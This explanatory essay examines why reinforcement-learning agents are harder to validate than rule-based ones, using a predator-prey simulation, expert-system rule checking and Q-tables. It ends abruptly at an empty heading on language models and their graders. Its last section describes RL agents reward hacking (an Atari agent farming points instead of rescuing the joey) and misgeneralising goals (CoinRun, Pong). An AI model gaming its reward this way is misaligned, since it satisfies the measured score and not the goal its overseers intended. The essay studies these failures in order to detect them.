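# Why behaviour learned by reinforcement learning is harder to validate than hand-written rules

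## Rules, learned policies and the meaning of validation

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour in a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its settings so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. Engineers and scientists use it to control robots, play games, train language models and drive the simulated people and animals in scientific models. The older method is to write the behaviour down as a list of rules, each pairing a situation with an action, which anyone who knows the notation can read before running the program. Training usually produces a neural network instead, which is a large collection of numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the program will do. This makes validation, which roughly means checking that the behaviour is what its maker wanted, a research problem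 of its own. The problem arises wherever people use reinforcement learning, but researchers who build agent-based models have stated it most directly.

### Agents that follow rules

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individual agents act and interact while the modeller observes the overall pattern. According to Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, its defining feature is that it explicitly represents each entity in the target system and each interaction between them. Other kinds of model use averages or a single representative agent. Each agent typically has a local state and a set of rules for acting on it. The rules are usually simple, but *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) notes that repeated interaction between agents can produce complex behaviour that nobody wrote into the model.

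A condition-action rule has the form "if this condition holds, do this action". An agent's rule set consists of all its rules and the order or priority that determines which rule applies when several conditions hold at once.

Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall (2022), in *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM*, built a small predator-prey model in the game engine Unity with one rule-based agent, a predator. It roams a flat surface with barriers that block both sight and movement, and it sees prey inside a cone 80 degrees wide with a radius of 10.33 units. Its two rules are to chase prey that is within view and to move randomly while the simulation is running. Both rules apply whenever prey is in view, so the rules alone don't determine what the predator does. According to the accompanying text, it moves randomly only until prey enters its cone of vision. With that information, a reader can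 work out on paper whether the predator will give chase for any arrangement of predator, prey and barriers.

### Agents that learn

A prey agent senses its surroundings by ray-casting, in which imaginary lines run outward from it and register the objects they hit. A trained neural network, rather than a set of hand-written rules, turns these readings into movement. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units each.

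OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines a few terms needed to describe such an agent. The state, written s, is the situation at one moment. Strictly, a state describes the world completely, while an observation covers only what the agent can sense. A predator behind a barrier is part of the state even though the prey on the other side cannot sense it. Most notation does not distinguish the two terms.

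A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The predator's rules are a policy even though they were not learned. They give chasing a probability of 1 when prey is in view and otherwise spread the probability over the possible random moves. For the prey, the network computes π(a|s) using its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

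The reward is the number that an agent receives after an action. Olmez and colleagues scattered positive and negative points over the surface at random, and a point reappears somewhere else once a prey agent has collected it. A positive point earns +1, a negative point costs 0.2, and being caught, which happens when the predator touches the prey, costs 1. Training aims at the long-run total of these numbers, the return. In its discounted form, later rewards count for less:

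R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Olmez and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. Suppose a prey agent collects a positive point now (+1), runs into a negative point 10 steps later (−0.2), and the predator catches it at step 50 (−1). The plain sum is −0.2, but the discounted return is 1 − 0.2 × 0.99¹⁰ − 0.99⁵⁰, or about +0.21. Whether this episode counts as a failure or a modest success depends on γ, which looks like a technical setting and is easy to leave at its default.

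A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment from start to finish. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* uses the word for both the run and its record, the sequence of states, actions and rewards.

Training starts with a network whose weights are more or less arbitrary, so the prey wander about. The training program runs this policy for a while, records what happened, and estimates for each action whether the return was better or worse than expected from that state. It then adjusts the weights to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable, and repeats the process with the new weights. Olmez and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version of this loop that discourages large changes to the policy in any single adjustment. They trained one network for 580,000 time steps with the predator present and two for a million steps each, one with the predator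 and one without it. They then attached the trained networks to the prey and ran each test condition fifty times.

*Artificial Utopia* (2025) argues that hand-written rules, such as a fixed savings rate in an economic model, often fail to capture how people adapt, whereas reinforcement learning lets the modeller state a goal and leave the agents to learn the behaviour. Olmez and colleagues similarly object that modellers often derive rules from historical data, which can limit the agents to a narrow set of behaviours.

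### Verification, validation and three questions

Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification ensures that the computer program correctly implements the model its builders designed. Validation establishes that the model is accurate enough for its intended use under the conditions where it is meant to apply. A model that is valid for one purpose may therefore be invalid for another. Sargent advises modellers to specify the accuracy they need before development starts or very early in it, and warns that success under many test conditions does not guarantee validity under every condition.

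Software engineers make much the same distinction. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) defines verification as comparing two descriptions, such as a program and its specification, and validation as comparing a description with what people actually need. Specifications contain mistakes because people write them, and a program can conform perfectly to a mistaken specification. Validation also requires human judgment, which leaves room for disagreement.

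"Is this what the modeller intended?" then breaks into three questions:

1. Does the agent do what the specification requires?
2. Does the specification express the modeller's intention?
3. Does the intention fit the real system that the model represents?

Sargent's "computerized model verification" checks whether the program matches its specification. His "conceptual model validation" checks whether the theories and assumptions behind the model are reasonable for its purpose, and his "operational validation" checks whether the model's output is accurate enough for that purpose. Operational validation tests everything at once, and Sargent points out that a deficiency found there may come from any of the earlier steps.

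For the predator, all three questions have a clear meaning. A modeller can place a prey agent inside the vision cone, with no barrier in between, and see whether the code makes the predator chase it. On reading the rule, the modeller may also notice an omission, such as that the predator never tires, and decide whether it was intended. Biologists need field data to determine whether real predators hunt this way, because reading the code cannot show it.

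For the prey, even the specification is unclear. The modeller wrote down reward values, an environment and some training settings. Checking that the program subtracts 1 at every capture verifies the reward but not the behaviour. No line of the model requires the prey to hide, so an agent that never hides breaks no written requirement. The intended behaviour is described in the text of the paper instead. Olmez and colleagues expected the prey to evade the predator, forage and use the environment for hiding, and they based these expectations partly on research into how fish respond to pursuit. Finding out whether three reward values express that intention requires training the agents and then studying what they do. Olmez and colleagues make no claim that the model fits real animals, since they set out to build an illustrative model and not an empirically validated account of predators and prey.

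### The claim of 2022

Olmez and colleagues name two obstacles to using reinforcement learning in agent-based models. The first is that it takes many orders of magnitude more computation than traditional decision rules. The second is that there are "no systematic methods available to validate the behaviours that emerge from RL", whereas they consider condition-action rules relatively easy to inspect, because the modeller has written each action into the model as a rule and so knows which one the agent is applying. They later write that there are no agreed-upon methods in the literature for identifying and interpreting what trained agents do. They resorted to watching recordings frame by frame, which they consider slow and perhaps unsuitable for more complex models.

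Olmez and colleagues compare validating learned behaviour with inspecting written rules, which is a much smaller task. Someone who has read "if prey is in view, chase it" knows what one predator will do at one moment, but not what a whole population of such agents will do together or whether the result will resemble anything in nature. Galán and colleagues, writing about hand-written models, reject the idea that the programmer at least knows precisely what the code does. They quote the sociologist Nigel Gilbert's advice to assume that every simulation contains bugs, however carefully its author designed it. *Methods That Support the Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Collins, Koehler and Lynch, 2024) reports that no universally accepted approach exists for assessing a simulation of any kind.

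The lack of an agreed validation method therefore does not by itself distinguish learned agents from written ones. A more defensible claim is that learning adds new difficulties to validation, which was already hard. Tilbury (2022) supports this claim in *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*. He reviewed four long-standing problems of agent-based economics and concluded that reinforcement learning could help with one of them, the representation of the agent. It did not relieve the problem of interpretability, under which he places verification and validation.

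Recent papers still describe learned agents as hard to validate and rule-based agents as easier to interpret. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of simulated epidemic control, describes assessing such models as challenging and the metrics for comparing algorithms as poorly standardised. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses rule-based agents as the transparent benchmark for agents run by language models, because an observer can link the rule-based agents' behaviour directly to explicit parameters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the validation methodology for language-model agents in social simulations "nascent". It therefore gives such agents only the strategic planning decisions in its own model and leaves market mechanics and scoring to rules. These remarks come from papers about other subjects, so they are good evidence that modellers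 still feel the lack of a method but weaker evidence that none exists.

Three separate things make the prey harder to check than the predator.

A reviewer cannot read the learned representation. The prey's network has 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and none of them has a label such as "predator" or "hide".

A learned policy is specified indirectly, through the process that trains it. *VISA* (2026), a protocol for describing agent-based models so that others can reproduce them, defines a learned component by its training configuration: the algorithm, its settings, the data and the random seed. It treats reproducibility as the real difficulty with such agents and sees no special problem in specifying them, since it records what goes into a decision and what comes out, whatever the mechanism in between. That may well be enough to rebuild the same agent, but even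 a complete training configuration does not show whether the prey will hide. Being able to read the network would not remove this difficulty, because the modeller would still have to compare the trained behaviour with an intention that the configuration does not state.

And the behaviour unfolds in a closed loop, in which the agent's actions change the situations that it meets next. OpenAI's introduction gives the probability of a rollout τ of T steps under a policy π as

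P(τ|π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

where ρ₀ is the probability of the starting state, P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the environment moves to the next state after the action, and the product runs over all steps from t = 0 to T − 1. The policy enters at every step, so a small difference in an early action can lead to quite different states later on. A prey agent that happens to keep to the edge of the surface will seldom meet the predator, and recordings of its runs will then hold little evidence of what it does at close range. The predator acts in a closed loop as well, but for a situation that never came up in any run, the modeller can still look up the rule.

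## Reading a rule set and reading a trained network

Engineers can check a rule set systematically as well as read it through. Researchers worked out the standard checks in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules collected from human specialists. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, based on a 1982 article, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on chemotherapy at a Stanford cancer clinic. They regarded testing as essential, but noted that even hundreds of trial cases rarely guarantee that a rule set is free of faults. Checking the rules themselves can also begin before the system is complete enough to run.

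### Systematic checks

The ONCOCIN checker covers four faults:

- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the broader rule applies whenever the narrower one does.
- Missing rules: a situation calls for a decision and no rule supplies it.

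The program first groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, it makes a table with one row for every combination of values of the conditions in those rules. It then enters each rule in every row where that rule applies. Two ordinary rules with different results in the same row conflict, and an empty row suggests a missing rule.

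The rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan, for example, depend on whether the blood counts allow a normal dose, whether this is the first chemotherapy cycle, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Each condition has two values that matter, so the table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. In one row two rules gave the same dose, in another two rules gave different doses, and two rows were empty. One of the empty rows covered first-cycle patients who needed a reduced dose because of their blood counts and had not just had significant radiation. In another row two rules gave different doses without conflicting, because one was a default, which ONCOCIN tries only after all the ordinary rules have failed.

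Of the three kinds of overlap, only conflict is certain to be an error. Suwa and colleagues point out that redundant rules do no harm in a system that stops at the first successful rule, until someone changes one of the pair and forgets the other. A system that adds up evidence will count the same evidence twice if it has redundant rules. Empty rows may describe patients who cannot exist, such as pregnant men, so an expert has to decide which rows matter. While ONCOCIN was being built, the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, mostly because a rule had the wrong context and so appeared in the wrong table.

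*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes a later program, CHECK, written for Lockheed's expert systems. CHECK also finds circular rules, which depend on one another's conclusions, and unreachable and dead-end clauses. A dead-end clause is a condition that no rule establishes and the user never supplies, so a rule containing it can never fire. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987) adds a check for unnecessary conditions, which make no difference to the conclusion.

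### The predator's two rules

The corresponding table for Olmez and colleagues' predator has two rows, one for when prey is in view and one for when it is not. The rule "move randomly while the simulation is running" applies in both, so neither row is empty. The rule "chase the prey if the prey is within view" applies only in the first row, where it conflicts with the rule to move randomly.

Putting the rules in priority order removes the conflict, but the order has to be right. Suppose the program tries the rules in order and stops at the first that applies. The predator hunts if the chase rule comes first, but if the random-movement rule comes first, the program never reaches the chase rule, because random movement is always available, and the predator wanders past its prey. The predator's behaviour therefore depends on an order that neither rule states.

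The rules also don't specify which prey the predator chases when two are in view. Olmez and colleagues list among the predator's variables a record of all the targets it has seen, so the program can hold several candidates. The predator might chase the nearest or the first on the list, and the choice affects what the prey have to learn. If the predator always turns to the nearest prey, for example, one prey agent can escape when another crosses the predator's path.

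A table-based checker would miss this gap because it takes its columns from the conditions the rules already mention, and "prey in view" is either true or false, however many prey there are. A human reader sees the gap because they know the model contains several prey. Finding both faults takes about a minute, and one line repairs them: if any prey is in view, chase the nearest; otherwise, move randomly.

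Even the repaired line leaves out a lot, because "chase" only names a procedure. In one recording, Olmez and colleagues saw a prey agent dodge and the predator run into the barrier behind it. Neither rule mentions barriers, so to predict the collision, a reader would have to work through the code for the chase to see how it steers.

### Large rule sets

The predator is about the easiest case for inspection. The ONCOCIN method needs one table row for every combination of conditions, so a group of rules with 20 yes-or-no conditions would need 2²⁰ rows, or just over a million. Suwa and colleagues kept their tables small by checking each group separately, which they could do because no two groups set the same quantity in the same context. Because ONCOCIN treats every value as known with certainty, no two rows in a table can apply to the same patient at once, as they could in a system that works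 with degrees of certainty.

Large rule sets also depend on knowledge that no single rule expresses. Clancey's 1983 article *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* examined MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing and treating infections. He had tried to teach medical students from its rules and found that they lacked much of what a student needs. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN does not include this reason. A reader can see exactly what the rule does and still be unable to judge whether it should hold for a child with a dangerous infection and no good alternative.

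Clancey also found that some MYCIN rules exist mainly to control when other rules run, although they look the same as rules about medicine. The order of conditions within a rule affects which possibilities the program pursues first. The order of the rules does too, and it has no medical reason behind it, because MYCIN follows the order in which people typed them in. If the rule that mentions alcoholism has a lower number than the rule that mentions steroids, the program asks the doctor about alcoholism first.

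The best-known maintenance record is that of XCON, originally called R1, which Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON checked that the many components in a customer's computer order would work together and planned where to put them in the cabinets. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, reports that the system had about 750 rules when it reached DEC in 1980. DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from the university before they could maintain it themselves, and by then it had about 1,000 rules. It later grew to 2,500. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

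By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language for its successor. Wright (1993) says the most serious drawback to appear after the system went into use was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance problem a "nightmare" and trace much of it to rules whose function nobody had clearly specified. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* reports similar trouble in other large rule programs, where rules apply when they should not or run in an unpredictable or wrong order, and attributes both problems to how the program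 selects its next rule.

Some of XCON's difficulty had little to do with reading rules. The products changed constantly, and Polit notes that most of the first maintainers were not experts in artificial intelligence and none knew the programming language. But anyone who changes a rule needs to predict its effect on the rest of the system, and inspection is supposed to make that possible. With 6,200 rules, there are about 19 million pairs that might interact, and many effects run through chains of several rules. Olmez and colleagues state that a modeller can relatively easily inspect condition-action rules, which is true of their predator but not of rule sets in general.

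### From one agent to the whole model

In an agent-based model, inspection can fail even when the rule set is tiny. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) is the classic demonstration. The economist Thomas Schelling placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line to represent two groups of people. Each person wants at least four of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to belong to their own group. Anyone dissatisfied moves to a place that meets this condition.

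A reader can apply this rule to any person in the line by checking that person's neighbours, but the overall outcome is harder to predict because each move can change what other people want to do. A star with exactly four stars among its eight neighbours is content. If one of those four leaves and a zero ends up in the neighbourhood instead, the count falls to three and the star wants to move. Its departure then changes the count for others. Schelling found much stronger separation than the individual preferences would suggest, and concluded that there is "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results".

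Pancs and Vriend (2003) gave every agent a strict preference for perfect integration and let each one move to the best place available, yet they still obtained segregation. Someone who read only the agents' preferences would probably predict integration. Schelling also warns that we usually can't infer what individuals want from the overall pattern. Reproducing a segregated city is therefore little evidence that a model's agents have the right motives.

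Galán and colleagues explain that reading a simulation's code is generally not enough to learn its result. The calculation is so involved that the code is often close to the shortest description of it, so the modeller generally has to run it. They also distinguish two ways a modeller can misunderstand a model. One is an error, which occurs when the program differs from what its developer believes it to be, for example when a programmer means to loop through all the agents but writes code that covers only some of them.

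Reading a program can reveal an error, but only to someone who knows what its author intended. A program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 contains no error if its author wanted that. Some errors are also very hard to see. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, so a rule that tests whether an agent's balance is negative can give the wrong answer even though every line looks right.

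Galán and colleagues use the term "artefact" for an important result that comes from an assumption the developer considered unimportant. For example, a developer might divide a landscape into square cells just to get the program running, and find a striking pattern that disappears with hexagonal cells. Comparing the code with the specification won't expose the problem, because the code does what the developer thinks it does. The developer has to change the assumption and run the model again.

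Reading the rules is still useful for a single agent, and often shows how it will behave in a whole class of states, since "if prey is in view" covers every position the prey could occupy within the predator's cone of vision. Replacing the rules with a trained network removes most of this benefit and makes the behaviour of the whole population no easier to predict.

### The contents of the network

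To count all the numbers in the prey's network, with its two layers of 128 units, one also needs the number of inputs and outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the prey receives 50 sensor readings and chooses among five actions. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every reading by a weight, adds the products together with a further number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function f. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and a last step turns five scores into five probabilities:

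h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂)

π(a|s) = softmax(W₃h₂ + b₃)

Here x stands for the 50 readings, each W is a grid of weights, each b is a list of biases, and softmax is the function that converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The count is then:

| Part of the network | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings to first layer | 50 × 128 = 6,400 | 128 | 6,528 |
| First to second layer | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | 128 | 16,512 |
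| Second layer to actions | 128 × 5 = 640 | 5 | 645 |
| Whole network | 23,424 | 261 | 23,685 |

None of the 23,685 numbers represents a condition, because what the prey has learned about predators is spread across many weights, which also affect its actions when no predator is near. Editing a rule changes the agent's behaviour where that rule applies, but changing one weight can shift the probabilities of all five actions in many unrelated states.

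Anyone with the network file can enter 50 readings, carry out about 23,000 multiplications and obtain the exact probability of each action. But there is no short description of the network's behaviour that covers many states at once.

In principle, such a network can be rewritten as rules. Suppose f is the common function max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a toy network with one reading, the distance d to the predator, and one hidden unit, h = max(0, 5 − d). Let the score for fleeing be 2h and the score for foraging be 1, and let the prey take the action with the higher score. If d is 5 or more, h is zero and the prey forages. If d is below 5, then h = 5 − d, and the prey flees when 2(5 − d) exceeds 1, that is, when d is below 4.5. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "flee if the predator is closer than 4.5, otherwise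 forage".

The same method works for the full network. Each hidden unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, can first check whether each of the 128 units in the first layer is on. The answers reduce the first layer to a fixed formula, so whether each second-layer unit is on again depends on a weighted sum of the 50 readings. After 256 answers, the five action scores are also weighted sums, and a few comparisons show which is highest. The tree therefore chooses the same action that the network rates most probable. If f is a smooth curve, such a tree can only approximate the network, although over a bounded range of readings it can get as close as the modeller likes.

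Nobody could read the resulting tree. A network with 256 units has 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁷⁷, conceivable on-off patterns. Most of them are geometrically impossible, but with 50 readings the first layer alone can still divide the possible inputs into as many as 3 × 10³⁶ regions. Each question in the tree is also hard to interpret, because it asks whether a weighted sum of 50 readings exceeds some threshold. Many neighbouring branches will end in the same action, so a much smaller tree may describe the behaviour nearly as well. Some algorithms extract such trees, which are readable but only approximate the network.

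The ONCOCIN checks are no help with the network, because it passes all of them automatically. It produces exactly one set of probabilities for every possible input, so it has no missing cases and no conflicts. An untrained network with random weights passes just as well. Missing cases and conflicts arise in a rule set because people write rules one at a time and lose track of how they fit together. A conflict between rules usually shows where someone's intention was unclear or went wrong, and the network's weights contain no comparable traces of an intention.

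### Learning and representation

The trouble with reading the prey's policy comes from its representation, and learning does not always produce a representation of this kind. Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, can store what an agent has learned in a plain table. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-rated actions afterwards. After every step the program adjusts one entry:

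Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and α (the learning rate) sets the size of the adjustment. The following table shows invented values for a simplified prey agent that detects only two things about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest value.

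| Predator in view | Barrier nearby | Forage | Hide | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

This agent learned its behaviour entirely from reward, yet a reader can see all of it in the table. It forages when there is no predator and runs from a predator in the open. With a predator in view and a barrier nearby, it keeps foraging because 0.45 is higher than 0.40, although Olmez and colleagues hoped it would hide. A reader can find this fault as quickly as those in the predator's rules. The table does not show the cause, which might be the reward values, too little training or bad luck, and the modeller still has to specify the intended behaviour to judge what the agent does.

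Agents this simple do appear in published work, including a model of technology uptake. The table becomes too large when the agent has to observe more variables. The number of state-action combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, which Olmez and colleagues list among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning. If each of 50 sensor readings had only ten possible levels, the table would need 10⁵⁰ rows. A network avoids storing a separate row for each state by using the same weights for all of them, which also makes it unreadable.

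Hand-written programs can be unreadable too, as DEC found with XCON, and a small learned table is easier to inspect than 6,200 written rules. In practice, learned behaviour is still usually harder to read than written rules, because modellers tend to use reinforcement learning when they cannot write the behaviour down briefly, and a small table is rarely enough in those cases. Even a large hand-written program has an advantage over a network of any size, because a person wrote each rule for a purpose, and a maintainer can look for that purpose in the comments or ask the author.

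### One network among many

Even if a modeller understood the prey's network completely, that understanding would apply only to that network. Training starts from random weights, places the agents and the points at random, and samples the prey's actions from a probability distribution, so a second run with the same reward, environment and settings will produce different weights and may produce different behaviour.

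Olmez and colleagues trained only one network per set-up, so their fifty runs per condition repeat the test, not the training. To compare training lengths, they scored the prey by adding up the average rewards and penalties for each condition. The prey trained for 580,000 steps scored 207 on average and those trained for a million steps scored 565, with standard deviations of 34 and 53 across the runs. The gap is large, about eight standard deviations, but these deviations measure how much the score varies when the same network is run again. They don't measure how much two networks would differ if both had trained for 580,000 steps.

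The comparison therefore covers only two networks, one from each set-up. It shows convincingly that they differ, but it is only weak evidence that the length of training caused the difference. Olmez and colleagues attribute the different training results of these two set-ups to chance, since the prey, the points and the predator start each round in random positions. Their settings also make the adjustments steadily smaller towards the end of training, so the shorter run is not the same as the first part of the longer one.

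The prey with shorter training avoided the centre of the surface, where the predator spent much of its time. Those with longer training crossed most of the surface, and the predator caught them more often, an average of 73 times per run compared with 55. A reviewer who had examined only the network with shorter training might have reported that prey learn to avoid the centre. To find out whether that is typical, someone would have to train many networks with identical settings and count how many show this behaviour.

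Two training runs can produce the same behaviour with weights that look unrelated, so comparing the weights directly would not show whether two networks behave alike. If a programmer swaps two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, the numbers in the file change places but the network behaves exactly as before. The 128 units of one layer can be arranged in 128! different orders, a number with 216 digits. Recording the random seed, as the VISA protocol requires, lets others rebuild the same network, but it does not show what another seed would have produced. Two programmers given the same specification will also write different code, but a finished rule file stays the same each time the model runs.

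Olmez and colleagues attached finished networks to their prey, so the tests ran the policy that training had produced. In other simulations the agents keep learning during the run, so an inspection describes them only at the moment it took place. With the small table above, a single capture can reverse the behaviour that the reader noted. Suppose that the prey forages near a barrier with the predator in view, and the predator catches it. If the capture ends the episode, the reward is −1 and α is 0.1, the value of foraging there falls from 0.45 to 0.45 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.45) = 0.305. Hiding, at 0.40, now has the highest value, so the agent will hide the next time it is in that situation. In a population of a thousand such agents, each has its own table and its own history of captures.

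Half of XCON's rules also changed every year, but an engineer made each change deliberately and could check it before it took effect. A modeller can prevent learning agents from changing after inspection by switching off learning beforehand and leaving it off. The agents then no longer adapt to anything new during the simulation, although adaptive behaviour is often the reason for using reinforcement learning.

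## Where the reward departs from what the modeller intended

The reward that Olmez and colleagues gave their prey encourages evasion only by penalising capture, and the penalty is small, since one capture cancels one positive point. A prey agent that collects two points before the predator catches it therefore earns more reward than one that stays safely behind a barrier and collects nothing.

### The prey's results

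In symbols, the score that Olmez and colleagues used to compare their prey is

score = P − 0.2N − C

P, N and C are the numbers of positive points, negative points and captures per run, averaged over fifty runs of equal length. The network that trained without the predator was tested both with and without it. The last column below is calculated from the paper's averages.

| Training | Predator in test | Positive points | Negative points | Captures | Score | Captures per positive point |
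|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 steps, with predator | Yes | 326.9 | 320.4 | 55.5 | 207.3 | 0.170 |
| 1,000,000 steps, with predator | Yes | 779.4 | 706.9 | 72.7 | 565.3 | 0.093 |
| 1,000,000 steps, no predator | Yes | 1,476.6 | 505.0 | 102.1 | 1,273.5 | 0.069 |
| 1,000,000 steps, no predator | No | 1,455.2 | 491.2 | 0 | 1,356.9 | 0 |

With the predator present, prey that had trained without one scored more than twice as much as prey that had trained with one for just as long. The prey trained without a predator were caught most often, 102 times per run, but had the fewest captures per positive point. Olmez and colleagues write in one place that the predator caught these prey less often than those trained with it, but their table shows the opposite.

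The right measure depends on what the modeller wanted. Because all runs last equally long, the raw count measures how often a prey agent is caught in a fixed time. Captures per point measure how much risk it runs for its food. Neither isolates avoidance, because prey that travel widely looking for points will meet the predator more often, even if they are just as good at escaping. To measure avoidance, the modeller would have to count how often a prey agent escapes once the predator has seen it, and compare that with prey that ignore the predator.

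The network that trained without the predator may come close to that comparison. When the predator joined the simulation, its prey foraged much as before and collected slightly more positive points, but the score fell by 83, mostly because of the 102 captures. The prey that trained with the predator for a million steps suffered 29 per cent fewer captures, but they also touched 25 per cent fewer points, good and bad combined. If the number of points touched is a rough guide to how much ground the prey covered, the two groups ran nearly the same risk, with 4.9 captures per hundred points for the prey that trained with the predator and 5.2 for those that trained without it. The prey with the shorter training had 8.6.

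Olmez and colleagues suggest that the prey in the second row learned to avoid the predator at the expense of foraging. That is possible, but it earned them much less reward, because they collected 697 fewer positive points than the inexperienced prey and were captured only 29 fewer times, and each capture subtracts a single point. A capture may have lowered the total reward by more during training, for example if it ended the episode and so prevented the prey from collecting further points. Otherwise, the training failed to find a good policy, since a network that had never seen a predator earned far more of the same reward in the same test. The prey with the shorter training also picked up almost as many negative points as positive ones, although the reward penalises negative points directly.

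Neither the score of 565 nor the score of 1,273 shows whether the prey learned to avoid the predator. A score adds up everything the reward counts, so an agent can make up for failure in one part with success in another.

### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Training can produce a policy that earns a high reward but does not do what the modeller wanted. In reward hacking, the reward function rewards behaviour the modeller did not intend, and the agent learns that behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct throughout training, but the agent learns to pursue a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in the training environment.

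The Atari game Kangaroo gives an example of reward hacking. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top of the screen to rescue her joey, and she earns points for punching the monkeys that get in her way. Agents rewarded with the game's points can learn to stay where the monkeys are and keep punching, without ever reaching the joey. This earns a high reward, but the people who chose the points as the reward wanted the joey rescued and assumed that a high score would require it.

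In the best-known case of goal misgeneralisation, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin (recounted in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was for taking the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted, so checking the reward would have revealed no mistake.

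In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report the same kind of failure in Pong, where agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They call this goal misalignment and define it as pursuing a side-goal that agrees with the intended goal in training but not in testing.

A modeller who sees unwanted behaviour can often tell which of the two failures it is by scoring the behaviour with the original reward. The monkey-puncher still earns plenty of points, so the reward needs correcting. The CoinRun agent earns nothing when it runs past the coin, so the fault is in what it learned rather than in the reward.

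Goal misgeneralisation cannot be detected from the scores during training. Suppose that the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, and that policy A heads for the coin while policy B heads for the right-hand end. Suppose also that both choose actions with the same probabilities in every state that can arise with the coin there. The probability of a rollout depends on the policy only through these action probabilities, π(aₜ|sₜ), so each possible rollout is as likely under A as under B. Their average rewards and learning curves will therefore differ only by chance, however many runs the modeller collects. The training program uses the same records, so it cannot favour either policy on the basis of reward. Which one emerges depends on something else, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

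A few exceptions in the training levels may not help much. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 100, and B always misses it there, B succeeds in 99 per cent of levels and A in all of them. A test of fifty random levels then has a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including no exceptions, in which case both get a perfect score.

If the intended goal and a proxy for it differ in enough training episodes, the agent can eventually learn the intended one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and at a random location in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went straight to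 the cheese only in the last phase. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, fell in steps. A modeller could easily have mistaken the level stretch before the last step for the end of training and kept an agent that was heading for the corner.

Something similar may have happened to the prey with the shorter training, which kept away from the centre. The predator was often there, so avoiding the centre and avoiding the predator required much the same movements. Those movements would differ if the predator patrolled the edge, but Olmez and colleagues did not test the prey against such a predator. If they had written "avoid the centre" as a rule, any reader could have pointed out the mistake.

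### Language models and their graders

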